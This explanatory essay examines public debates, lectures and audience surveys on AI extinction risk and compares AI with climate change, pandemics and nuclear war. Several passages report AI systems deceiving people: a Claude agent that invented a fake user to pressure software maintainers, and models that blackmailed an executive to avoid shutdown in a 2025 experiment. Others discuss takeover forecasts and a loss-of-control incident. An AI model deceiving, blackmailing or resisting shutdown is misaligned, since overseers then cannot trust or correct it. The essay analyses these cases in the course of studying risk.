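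The change of subject also leaves out moral questions that an ethics forum is well placed to discuss. May a company keep building a product that it believes could kill everyone if it also believes a rival would build something worse? Does it need the consent of the people it puts at risk, and how could eight billion people give it? Would extinction be bad only because everyone now alive would die, or also because all later generations would be lost? An audience doesn't need to understand neural networks to discuss any of this, but these questions hardly appear in these programmes, apart from DiCarlo's protest about consent and the humanists' clause on future generations.

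## Do public debates and lectures change what audiences think about AI extinction?

Programmes and summaries of ethics talks give little idea of what audiences thought. Some debate series do record audience opinion, because they pick the winner by audience vote. The best-known vote on whether AI threatens humanity's existence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. The speakers who denied the threat won by three percentage points, which is very weak evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

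### The Munk Debate

The motion at the Munk Debate that June was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the evening at Roy Thomson Hall as sold out. The Aurea Foundation, a charity set up by the mining magnate Peter Munk and his wife Melanie, has run the debates since 2008. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it. Mitchell had already argued a similar case against the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (2021), a Munk Debates podcast episode.

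The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand for the Canadian news site The Hub (2023). Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match human ones, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. A would-be mass murderer might get hold of an obedient system. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people were no longer in control or needed.

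Bengio also worried about misuse, and about a machine that controls or fools people just to keep running. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he did not know when superhuman AI would arrive. He said he would worry even if it was 20 years away, because people had spent decades doing "not much against climate change".

LeCun again compared making AI safe to making turbojets safe before anyone had invented them. He added that machines would not want to dominate anyone, because that drive comes from evolving in a social hierarchy, as baboons did, unlike orangutans. He also said that if criminals had powerful AI, the "good people", who are more numerous and better funded, would have even more powerful AI.

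Tegmark's rainforest example is a counterexample to the point about dominance, since loggers wipe out species they have no wish to rule. The point about good people's AI depends on those people being able to control it and on defence being able to keep up with attack. LeCun's example was software that removes terrorist propaganda from social media, where a few misses are tolerable, but missing a single engineered pathogen could be a catastrophe.

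Mitchell thought the press had exaggerated what AI could do. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She looked into the story and found that a person had typed in all the prompts, including one suggesting that it hire someone. She also argued that society's layers of institutions protect it against sudden shocks, which is a serious objection to predictions of extinction.

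Her claim that AI systems have "no agency of their own" is less convincing given the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

LeCun also conceded to Griffiths that chatbots like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would remain so if anyone reached human-level intelligence by making them bigger. This did not worry him, because he expected engineers to abandon the design within five years. His concession looks more important now because the leading companies were still building on large language models in late 2026, although his deadline has not passed.

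### How many people changed their minds?

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as "Swing: -3% (Con team win)". The organisers' tally, which a reader quoted below von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), was 67% for the motion before the debate and 64% after. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the opponents' gain at 4%. The same reader suspected rounding, which could easily explain the difference. For example, if support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the fall of 3.8 points would round to 4, but the rounded totals of 67 and 64 would differ by only 3.

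Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That is a mistake, because a swing is what remains after people who moved in opposite directions have cancelled each other out. If the same people voted both times, any of these would have produced the official result:

| Moved from for to against | Moved from against to for | Changed sides in total |
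| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 6.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 13% | 10% | 23% |
| 36% | 33% | 69% |

The second row shows what would have happened if the two teams had been equally persuasive, each winning over one in ten of the people who started out against it. LeCun and Mitchell would have gained 6.7 points from the 67% who initially disagreed with them, while Bengio and Tegmark would have gained 3.3 points from the other 33%. Support for the motion would have fallen to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%. Under the rules, the side that gains the most support wins, so a team that starts out unpopular has an advantage. LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

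It isn't clear that the same people voted both times. Von Wendt, who strongly favours Bengio and Tegmark's side, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to ask for votes by email. He did not know how many people replied. If nobody had changed their mind, but 45% of the motion's supporters and 51% of its opponents had answered the email, the result would still have been 64 to 36. A provisional count had put support at 61%, so late replies or corrections to the count moved the result by three points, as much as the official swing.

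Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they were open to changing their minds, but the result doesn't show whether they did.

Debate audiences are also self-selected. In 2018, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson took part in a public debate on AI ethics at the University of Bath. The organisers had the audience vote anonymously before and after, and hid the results until voting closed so that nobody could follow the crowd. In *Outcome of grand debate on AI ethics*, Bryson (2018) concluded that the local people who attend AI events were "largely techno optimist". In Toronto, two-thirds of the audience arrived believing that AI research threatened humanity's existence. Neither audience is a reliable guide to the general public.

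The motion was ambiguous too. Griffiths defined "existential" as the end of human civilisation or damage from which it could never recover, but in her interview Mitchell took it to mean killing essentially everyone. A voter who feared permanent rule by machines would have supported the motion under Griffiths's definition and opposed it under Mitchell's. "Poses" was also unclear, since someone who thought AI was dangerous but trusted engineers to make it safe in time could honestly have voted either way.

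### New York, 2016

A much larger swing had occurred on 9 March 2016, when Intelligence Squared US, the charity now called Open to Debate, held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The venue's advertisement, 92NY's *Don't Trust The Promise Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), mentions critics who call AI an "existential threat" and asks whether the *Terminator* films could become reality.

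Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* reports that 30% of the audience supported the motion before the debate, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. Afterwards, 59% supported it, 30% opposed it and 11% were undecided. Support rose by 29 points, and at least 11% of the audience must have stopped opposing the motion. Vice's reporter was one of those who switched. The woman in the next seat had abstained because she didn't know much about AI.

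However, the audience was hardly voting on extinction. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued for the motion with the writer Andrew Keen, began by conceding that AI research had promise and said he could attack only the "fantasy life" around it, according to Open to Debate's transcript. An audience member recalled on the IEET website that Lanier mocked *Terminator* scenarios and that his side worried mainly about jobs and culture. Scientific American's *Is artificial intelligence being oversold* describes the evening as basically a debate about hype. Someone persuaded that AI was overrated would have voted for the motion, and might have left less afraid of AI.

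The motion's negative wording also caused trouble. The moderator, John Donvan, warned people to be careful because the motion had "a negative in it", then gave a confused explanation of which button to press. The IEET account suggests that some people who distrusted AI voted against the motion by mistake and corrected themselves at the end, which would have counted as changing their minds. It also notes that because the biggest gain wins, a team's supporters could vote for the other side first and for their own side at the end. This tactic would also have worked in Toronto.

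These explanations for the defeat are reasonable, even though the IEET published them and its executive director, James Hughes, was one of the losing speakers. An online poll is another reason for caution, because viewers opposed the motion by 87 votes to 57. Vice calls this "slightly different" from the result in the hall, although it reversed the outcome.

### A yes-or-no vote on a probability

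Most people who argue about AI extinction are arguing about how likely it is, but a debate motion makes the audience choose between two sides. According to von Wendt's post, Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. A commenter on the post recalled Tegmark putting the asteroid risk at one in 100 million. On those figures, the two speakers' estimates differed by a factor of about ten million, which leaves a wide range for voters who agreed with neither.

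Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could reasonably vote for the motion, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is a terrible threat. Someone else with the same estimate could vote against it because they think AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. A speaker could also raise a listener's estimate from 5% to 40% without changing their vote, if the listener already supported the motion.

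Numbers are also easy to mishear in a debate. Von Wendt tabulated each speaker's views from a recording, and at first he listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of the existential risk. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If a well-informed viewer with a recording could make this mistake, people in the hall probably did too.

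One advantage of a debate over a lecture is that an opponent can challenge a story that a lecturer could leave uncorrected. Mitchell could do this with a story like the CAPTCHA one, in front of the people who had read it in the newspaper.

### Lectures for and against the warning

On 14 May 2019 Yorick Wilks, a specialist in getting computers to process human language, gave a free public lecture at Gresham College in London called *Is There Danger Ahead With AI*. According to the abstract (Wilks, 2019), he planned to argue that Stephen Hawking's and Nick Bostrom's fears of superintelligence "misrepresent the achievements and potential of AI". He thought other questions raised deeper ethical problems, such as how people should treat artificial "Companions" that look after the information from their whole lives.

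People now form attachments to chatbots, so he chose a good subject. His judgement about AI's potential was riskier. A lecturer in 2019 could accurately describe what AI had achieved, but the warning was about what it might do later, and it has since achieved far more.

Two and a half years later, Russell took the opposite view on a much more prominent platform, the BBC's Reith Lectures. His four lectures, broadcast on Radio 4 in December 2021 under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, covered the prospect of machines more capable than people, autonomous weapons, jobs, and how to keep machines under control. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was making a mistake. Listeners therefore heard a possible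 solution as well as a warning, and a debater with a six-minute opening has little time to explain both.

The audience did not vote on either lecturer's case. A listener's view could have shifted a long way without leaving any record.

### The Hinton Lectures

The Hinton Lectures in Toronto are newer and have a more definite purpose. The AI Safety Foundation, which Geoffrey Hinton co-founded, organises them and raises money from donors. The foundation aims to increase awareness and scientific understanding of AI's catastrophic risks, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*, an article the foundation sponsored. The other founding partner is the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector.

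The series began in 2024. In 2025 Owain Evans, who runs the research group Truthful AI, gave three talks, which the foundation also streamed online. Evans had found that a small amount of narrow training could make a language model praise dictators and give malicious advice. He told BetaKit not to assume that "these very smart CEOs have the answers when it comes to safety".

The third edition took place from 9 to 11 November 2026. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists the insurer Manulife as presenting partner and the telecoms company TELUS as an evening sponsor. An executive from each company sat on the second night's panel. Neither company obviously profits from a forecast of disaster, though both use AI and may benefit from looking responsible about it. The committee that nominates lecturers includes Hinton, METR head Beth Barnes, whose group tests AI systems,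 and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. All three work close to AI safety, so a sceptic like Wilks would be a surprising choice of lecturer.

The 2026 lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He was later technical director of the US AI Safety Institute and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke about aligning and governing AI systems and controlling those that improve themselves.

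### "Something like a coin flip"

Christiano opened the first lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", and said that even a takeover everyone survived would end human self-determination. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, but hoped it was lower because governments might slow the companies down.

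Christiano gave the better-known figure of 10% in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November, rather than in the lectures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline makes this rough statement of scale sound more precise than it was. He said the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

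The two forecasts are compatible, but only if they rest on different assumptions or the risk rises over time. A steady 10% risk each year gives a total risk of about 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk would have to be about 21% every year, or start lower and rise. Christiano's 50% forecast assumed the fastest possible development, and he told the Toronto audience that much of the risk lay beyond the first year.

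Some press coverage made a stronger claim than the lecture did. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, a leading AI researcher had told the Toronto audience that AI would probably kill most people. Christiano came closest to this when he said that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. But the most likely cause of death can be less likely than all the other causes combined. And if a takeover has an even chance of happening and might leave many people alive, it does not follow that AI will probably kill most of humanity.

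Constantin's headline calls Christiano an "OpenAI board member". The article reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, but people who saw only the headline could have taken the estimate as an insider's view.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report, concentrates on an example from the first lecture. During a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent created a fake user to persuade them that its request was reasonable. This is good evidence that a model can deceive people to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems could soon defeat every attempt to stop them.

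Field quotes nobody who disagrees with Christiano. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dismissed such fears in September, before Christiano gave his forecast. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted few people shared another of his views, that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better protection against theft.

A sceptic in the Toronto theatre could have asked how he got from the evidence to the number. In the podcast he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results show that AI is becoming more capable very quickly, but forecasting a takeover also requires judging what the systems will try to do and whether people could stop them.

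### What happened when an audience gave numbers

The most informative study of an audience comes from Harvard, where Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected from colleagues. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

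In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) avoided two of the problems with the Munk vote. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and had people choose from seven probability ranges instead of answering yes or no. They also matched each person's answers from before and after the event. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys.

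Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose eight points, from 57% to 65%, even though 39% of the group changed their answers. A vote like the one in Toronto would have missed most of these changes.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, though two people are too few to establish a trend. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have created the difference between them. The newcomers may have been hearing good arguments that the experts had already taken into account, or they may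 have been less able to spot the weaknesses in what Soares said.

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But a fluent speaker can also make people more confident without improving their understanding.

This audience had also chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was already 93%, and it rose to 96% afterwards. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement.

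The speaker and the moderator ran the study themselves, and people who had just heard Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The study had no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the change may have faded within a week. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or a sceptic such as Mitchell, then survey everyone again a few months later.

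## Is AI comparable to climate change, pandemics and nuclear war?

Organisers of debates and lectures have asked audiences whether AI threatens humanity, but seldom how it compares with other threats. Campaigners often make the comparison, usually to show that AI is as serious as a danger people already accept. AI resembles climate change, pandemics and nuclear war in that it could do enormous harm across borders. But specialists give it a higher chance of killing everyone than the other three, and they base that estimate on much less settled evidence.

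### Why pandemics and nuclear war?

The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the two comparisons in the center's press release, but not the omission. He said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI would need the same effort.

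Leaving out climate change does not necessarily mean that the organisers thought it less important. The words "such as" introduce examples, and climate scientists were among the signatories. Any explanation is a guess, but one likely reason is that the statement was about extinction, and few scientists expect warming to kill everyone. Another is that climate change divides American voters by party, which would have made it harder to gather signatures from both sides.

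Each comparison suggests a different speed. A nuclear war could begin minutes after an order, a new virus spreads over weeks or months, and warming takes decades. Comparing AI with nuclear war leads people to expect a sudden event. Climate change is a better model for the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The comparisons also suggest different people to blame. The nuclear comparison points to governments, which build the weapons and decide whether to fire them. Most viruses have no maker, so comparing AI to a pandemic makes AI sound like something that happens to people. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly criticizes a United Nations report for defining AI without mentioning the humans who develop and train the models. The climate comparison spreads the blame too widely. Almost everyone who drives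 or heats a home adds a little to warming, whereas private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which wrote the UN report.

The comparison with nuclear war suggests treaties, inspectors and control of rare materials as remedies for AI risk, while the comparison with pandemics suggests early detection and vaccines. Hendrycks was partly right about nuclear cooperation, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. But nine countries still have nuclear weapons, and luck has helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real, and he correctly decided it was a false alarm.

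### Chatonsky's two risks

In June 2026 The Ethics Centre in Sydney published an article that compares AI with climate change, which the 2023 statement did not mention. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) argues that humanity takes climate change seriously but barely takes AI seriously, and that this is an ethical failing as well as a policy problem. Chatonsky is a company director who invests in and advises Australian AI companies. He mentions these investments in the article and, according to a note at the end, used AI to help draft it.

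His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For the first time, humanity has identified two "civilisation-scale risks" at once: climate change and the loss of human control over AI.
2. It has built a large, though insufficient, response to climate change and almost none to AI.
3. An AI system does not need to be hostile to be catastrophic. It only needs to value something more than human wellbeing and be able to act on it.
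4. Experiments and warnings from the people who build AI show that the danger is real.
5. Climate change is the more certain risk, but AI could be worse, harder to reverse and sooner.
6. People should therefore act on both. Neglecting AI is a moral choice that "we" are making by inaction.

The first step in Chatonsky's argument is historically wrong. Scientists were warning about both global warming and nuclear winter in the 1980s, and governments had feared nuclear war for decades before that. He could drop the claim to novelty without weakening the rest of his case. But the 2023 statement he quotes also lists pandemics and nuclear war, and once these are included, the contrast is no longer between one danger that gets attention and one that doesn't.

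The gap in the second step is real, though Chatonsky exaggerates it. For climate, he lists the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars and compulsory disclosures by Australian companies. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. For AI, he finds a few underfunded institutes, voluntary commitments and a research community that would fit in one conference hall. He leaves out European law, which already required the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Money is also a poor measure of concern, because replacing power stations costs far more than testing software.

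The third step is the standard argument for AI risk, which Chatonsky illustrates with people who build a house on an ants' nest without any ill will towards the ants. His evidence is a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. Researchers placed sixteen models from several companies in a simulated office and gave them company emails showing that an executive planned to shut them down. Most of the models tried to blackmail the executive, but the researchers had deliberately left them few ways to reach their goals without doing harm. The experiment shows that models can choose to harm people, but it does not measure how often they would do so in ordinary work.

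Better evidence came a month after the article, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

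In the fifth step, the most careful part of the article, Chatonsky accepts that the probability of an AI disaster is less certain and that experts dispute how it would happen. His claim that the worst case is worse than severe climate change holds if AI kills everyone or takes permanent control, but not if people could stop the disaster and recover from it.

The last step is the weakest. It isn't a moral failing to respond less to a danger when the evidence for it is weaker, and Chatonsky concedes that people can measure climate change with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and governments took most of a century to act. Extinction risk from AI entered ordinary politics only in 2023, so even a fair-minded government would probably have done less about it so far than about climate change.

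A more modest version of the argument still holds despite this objection. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act on it. Waiting for evidence as good as that of climate science would be reasonable only if AI developed as slowly as the climate changes.

Chatonsky also writes that the burden of proof should lie with people who say everything is fine. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would keep the most advanced models off the market. Bengio said when the panel's first report came out that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026)). But Chatonsky asks for a scientific panel, a much milder measure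 that would cost an investor in AI companies very little. That does not make him insincere, since he spoke about the danger despite having some financial reason to keep quiet.

*Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (December 2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, uses the same contrast for the opposite purpose. It argues that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal". The blog is not a reliable guide to climate science, but its argument shows a gap in Chatonsky's reasoning. Unequal treatment alone doesn't show which danger people have misjudged, so he still needs evidence about AI itself.

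### An IPCC for AI

As a remedy, Chatonsky proposes a copy of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which he calls "the most successful institutional response humanity has ever built to a complex global risk". The IPCC, which governments created in 1988, assesses climate research but does not set limits on emissions. Its scientists write long reports, and governments then approve the summaries line by line.

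The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, has a better claim than the IPCC to be the most successful response. Its members phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the layer, which is now recovering. The IPCC's achievement is narrower but still important. Once a government has approved an IPCC summary, it cannot easily dispute the science in it.

Governments can also use this power to cause delay. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many wanted all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028, but India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in wanting the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions published afterwards. Governments also failed to agree on a budget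 at the meeting, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "profound disappointment".

The IPCC settled its 2027 budget at a resumed online session on 4 December but put off the timetable for its seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, co-chair of the IPCC's working group on climate science, said the IPCC's claim that it could continue its work was true, "but under very difficult conditions".

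The UN already had a scientific panel on AI when Chatonsky called for one. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, ten months before his article, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The panel released its preliminary report five days after the article came out. The following table compares his requests with what existed by December 2026. It draws on the panel's documents and on *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

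| What Chatonsky asked for | What existed by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An independent scientific body under the UN | The 40-member panel, whose findings need no UN approval |
| Insulation from AI companies and governments | Members serve in a personal capacity, but four have their main jobs at American technology companies |
| An assessment perhaps every six months | A report every year, with shorter briefs in between |
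| Shared testing facilities and definitions of dangerous capability | A definition of loss of control, but no shared testing system |
| Protection for researchers who notice problems first | Nothing from the panel, which cannot make law |
| A formal route into international policy | A yearly UN dialogue on AI governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026 |

Chatonsky therefore got most of the institution he wanted, but the panel has no power over companies. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel also covers only non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess an AI system that advises generals on whether to launch nuclear missiles.

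A second body does similar work. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a series of reports on the safety of general-purpose AI. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Governments and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio both leads this report and co-chairs the UN panel. This helps the two bodies work quickly and consistently, but a sceptic could reasonably object that their opinions are not fully independent.

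Both bodies avoid the IPCC's delays because governments do not approve their text. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, while the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after OpenAI disclosed it. Without that approval, however, governments have less reason to feel bound by the findings. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as reported in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). About 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so support from the 117 countries will have little effect if the US government ignores the panel.

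### The risks side by side

The table below treats AI risk as the risk of losing control of AI. The risk that someone uses an obedient AI system to make a virus or start a war belongs partly in another column.

| | AI | Climate change | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests and a few real incidents | Long measurements and well-tested physics | Many past outbreaks, but little experience of engineered ones | Two bombed cities, weapons tests and computer models |
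| Mechanism | A capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend | Greenhouse gases trap heat | A disease spreads faster than people can contain it | Blast, fire and radiation, then famine if smoke blocks sunlight |
| Time scale | Disputed, from a few years to many decades | Decades to centuries | Weeks to years | Hours for the attacks, years for the famine |
| Reversibility | Perhaps none after a takeover | Very slow, with some permanent losses | Societies have recovered from past pandemics | Slow, and perhaps incomplete |
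| Who can act | A few companies, their suppliers and their governments | Nearly everyone, but large emitters most | Governments, health services and laboratories | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Is extinction the likely outcome? | Experts disagree | No | No, though an engineered disease might come closer | No, though billions could die |

A full-scale nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, has no precedent. Alan Robock, the climate scientist who signed the 2023 statement, estimated with colleagues in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked the sun. That would still leave well over a billion people alive. The estimate has a firmer basis than any forecast of a future AI system's goals, because it rests on the physics of smoke and crops.

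The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction in a podcast episode, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). He says experts on other major risks have a better idea of the probabilities and of how bad the outcomes could be, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether anyone will build very powerful systems and whether those systems would threaten humanity. Ord had called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but he told the interviewer that it was "certainly less speculative now".

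Most of the change since then concerns the first disagreement. Ord explained that early language models might have levelled off near human ability because they learned by imitating human text. Developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets rewards for the correct ones. This helped models pass human level on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. This progress makes it harder to doubt that very capable machines are coming, but it is less informative about what they will do.

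The evidence on the second disagreement has moved from theory towards observation but has not settled it. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that researchers had since begun to see signs of deception and cheating in some advanced models. Some of the feared disasters would require such behaviour, but the behaviour alone falls far short of any of them.

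AI looks most like nuclear weapons in having a few points where governments could act to restrict it. The UN panel points out that at each of several stages of AI chip production, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. One of these companies is ASML in the Netherlands, which supplies machines that print the most advanced chips. A government that wanted to restrict AI could start with such companies, much as inspectors monitor uranium enrichment plants, but there is no similarly short list of companies for climate change.

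AI stops resembling nuclear weapons once somebody releases a model. Every new warhead needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone can copy a downloaded model at almost no cost. The developer can then do almost nothing to prevent misuse, so controls on AI have to work earlier than controls on nuclear weapons do.

### Numbers that rank the risks

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave 1 in 10 for AI with goals that conflict with human ones, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. These estimates cover human extinction as well as existential catastrophes that people survive.

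He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. On that basis, the chance for AI could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the chance for engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. The chance for climate change could reach only about 1 in 330, far below the lowest figure for AI.

Ord started his estimate for AI from what he took to be the usual expert view, that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. If the catastrophe requires such machines, his total of 1 in 10 implies a 1 in 5 chance of disaster once they exist, because 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. Someone who now thinks the machines are almost certain to arrive, and changes nothing else, should double the total to about 1 in 5. But other things may have changed too, including the quality of safety research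 and the number of companies competing to build these machines.

In a 2024 follow-up, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the danger from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest emissions scenarios looked less likely, and that the danger from nuclear war had grown. In the 2025 podcast he called AI a "very credible" threat to humanity's future but said it might not cause a catastrophe at all.

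Ord's figures are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament to collect estimates from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded them for persuading each other, but the two groups' estimates still differed widely.

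In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and "catastrophe" meant at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100. The experts in each row are specialists in that danger. The organisers' main ranking did not include climate change.

| Danger | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters |
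| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |

Whether AI or nuclear war deserves more attention depends partly on whether only extinction counts or any catastrophe does. The experts and the superforecasters both think AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord's figures also put AI first, by a factor of 100. For any catastrophe, the experts still put AI ahead, but the superforecasters think nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause one.

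The minister might try to settle this by using the superforecasters' figures to calculate expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them, or 800 million.

- For AI, a 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75% chance of a smaller catastrophe adds 14 million, which makes 44 million.
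- For nuclear war, the same calculation gives about 6 million from extinction and 31 million from smaller catastrophes, or 37 million in total.

AI ranks first by a small margin. If a smaller catastrophe would kill a fifth of humanity instead of a tenth, the totals become about 58 million for AI and 69 million for nuclear war. Nuclear war overtakes AI when that share passes about 14%. The calculation is rough because it subtracts one median from another, and it gives no weight to future generations. A minister who cared about everyone who might ever live would put AI first again, because only extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

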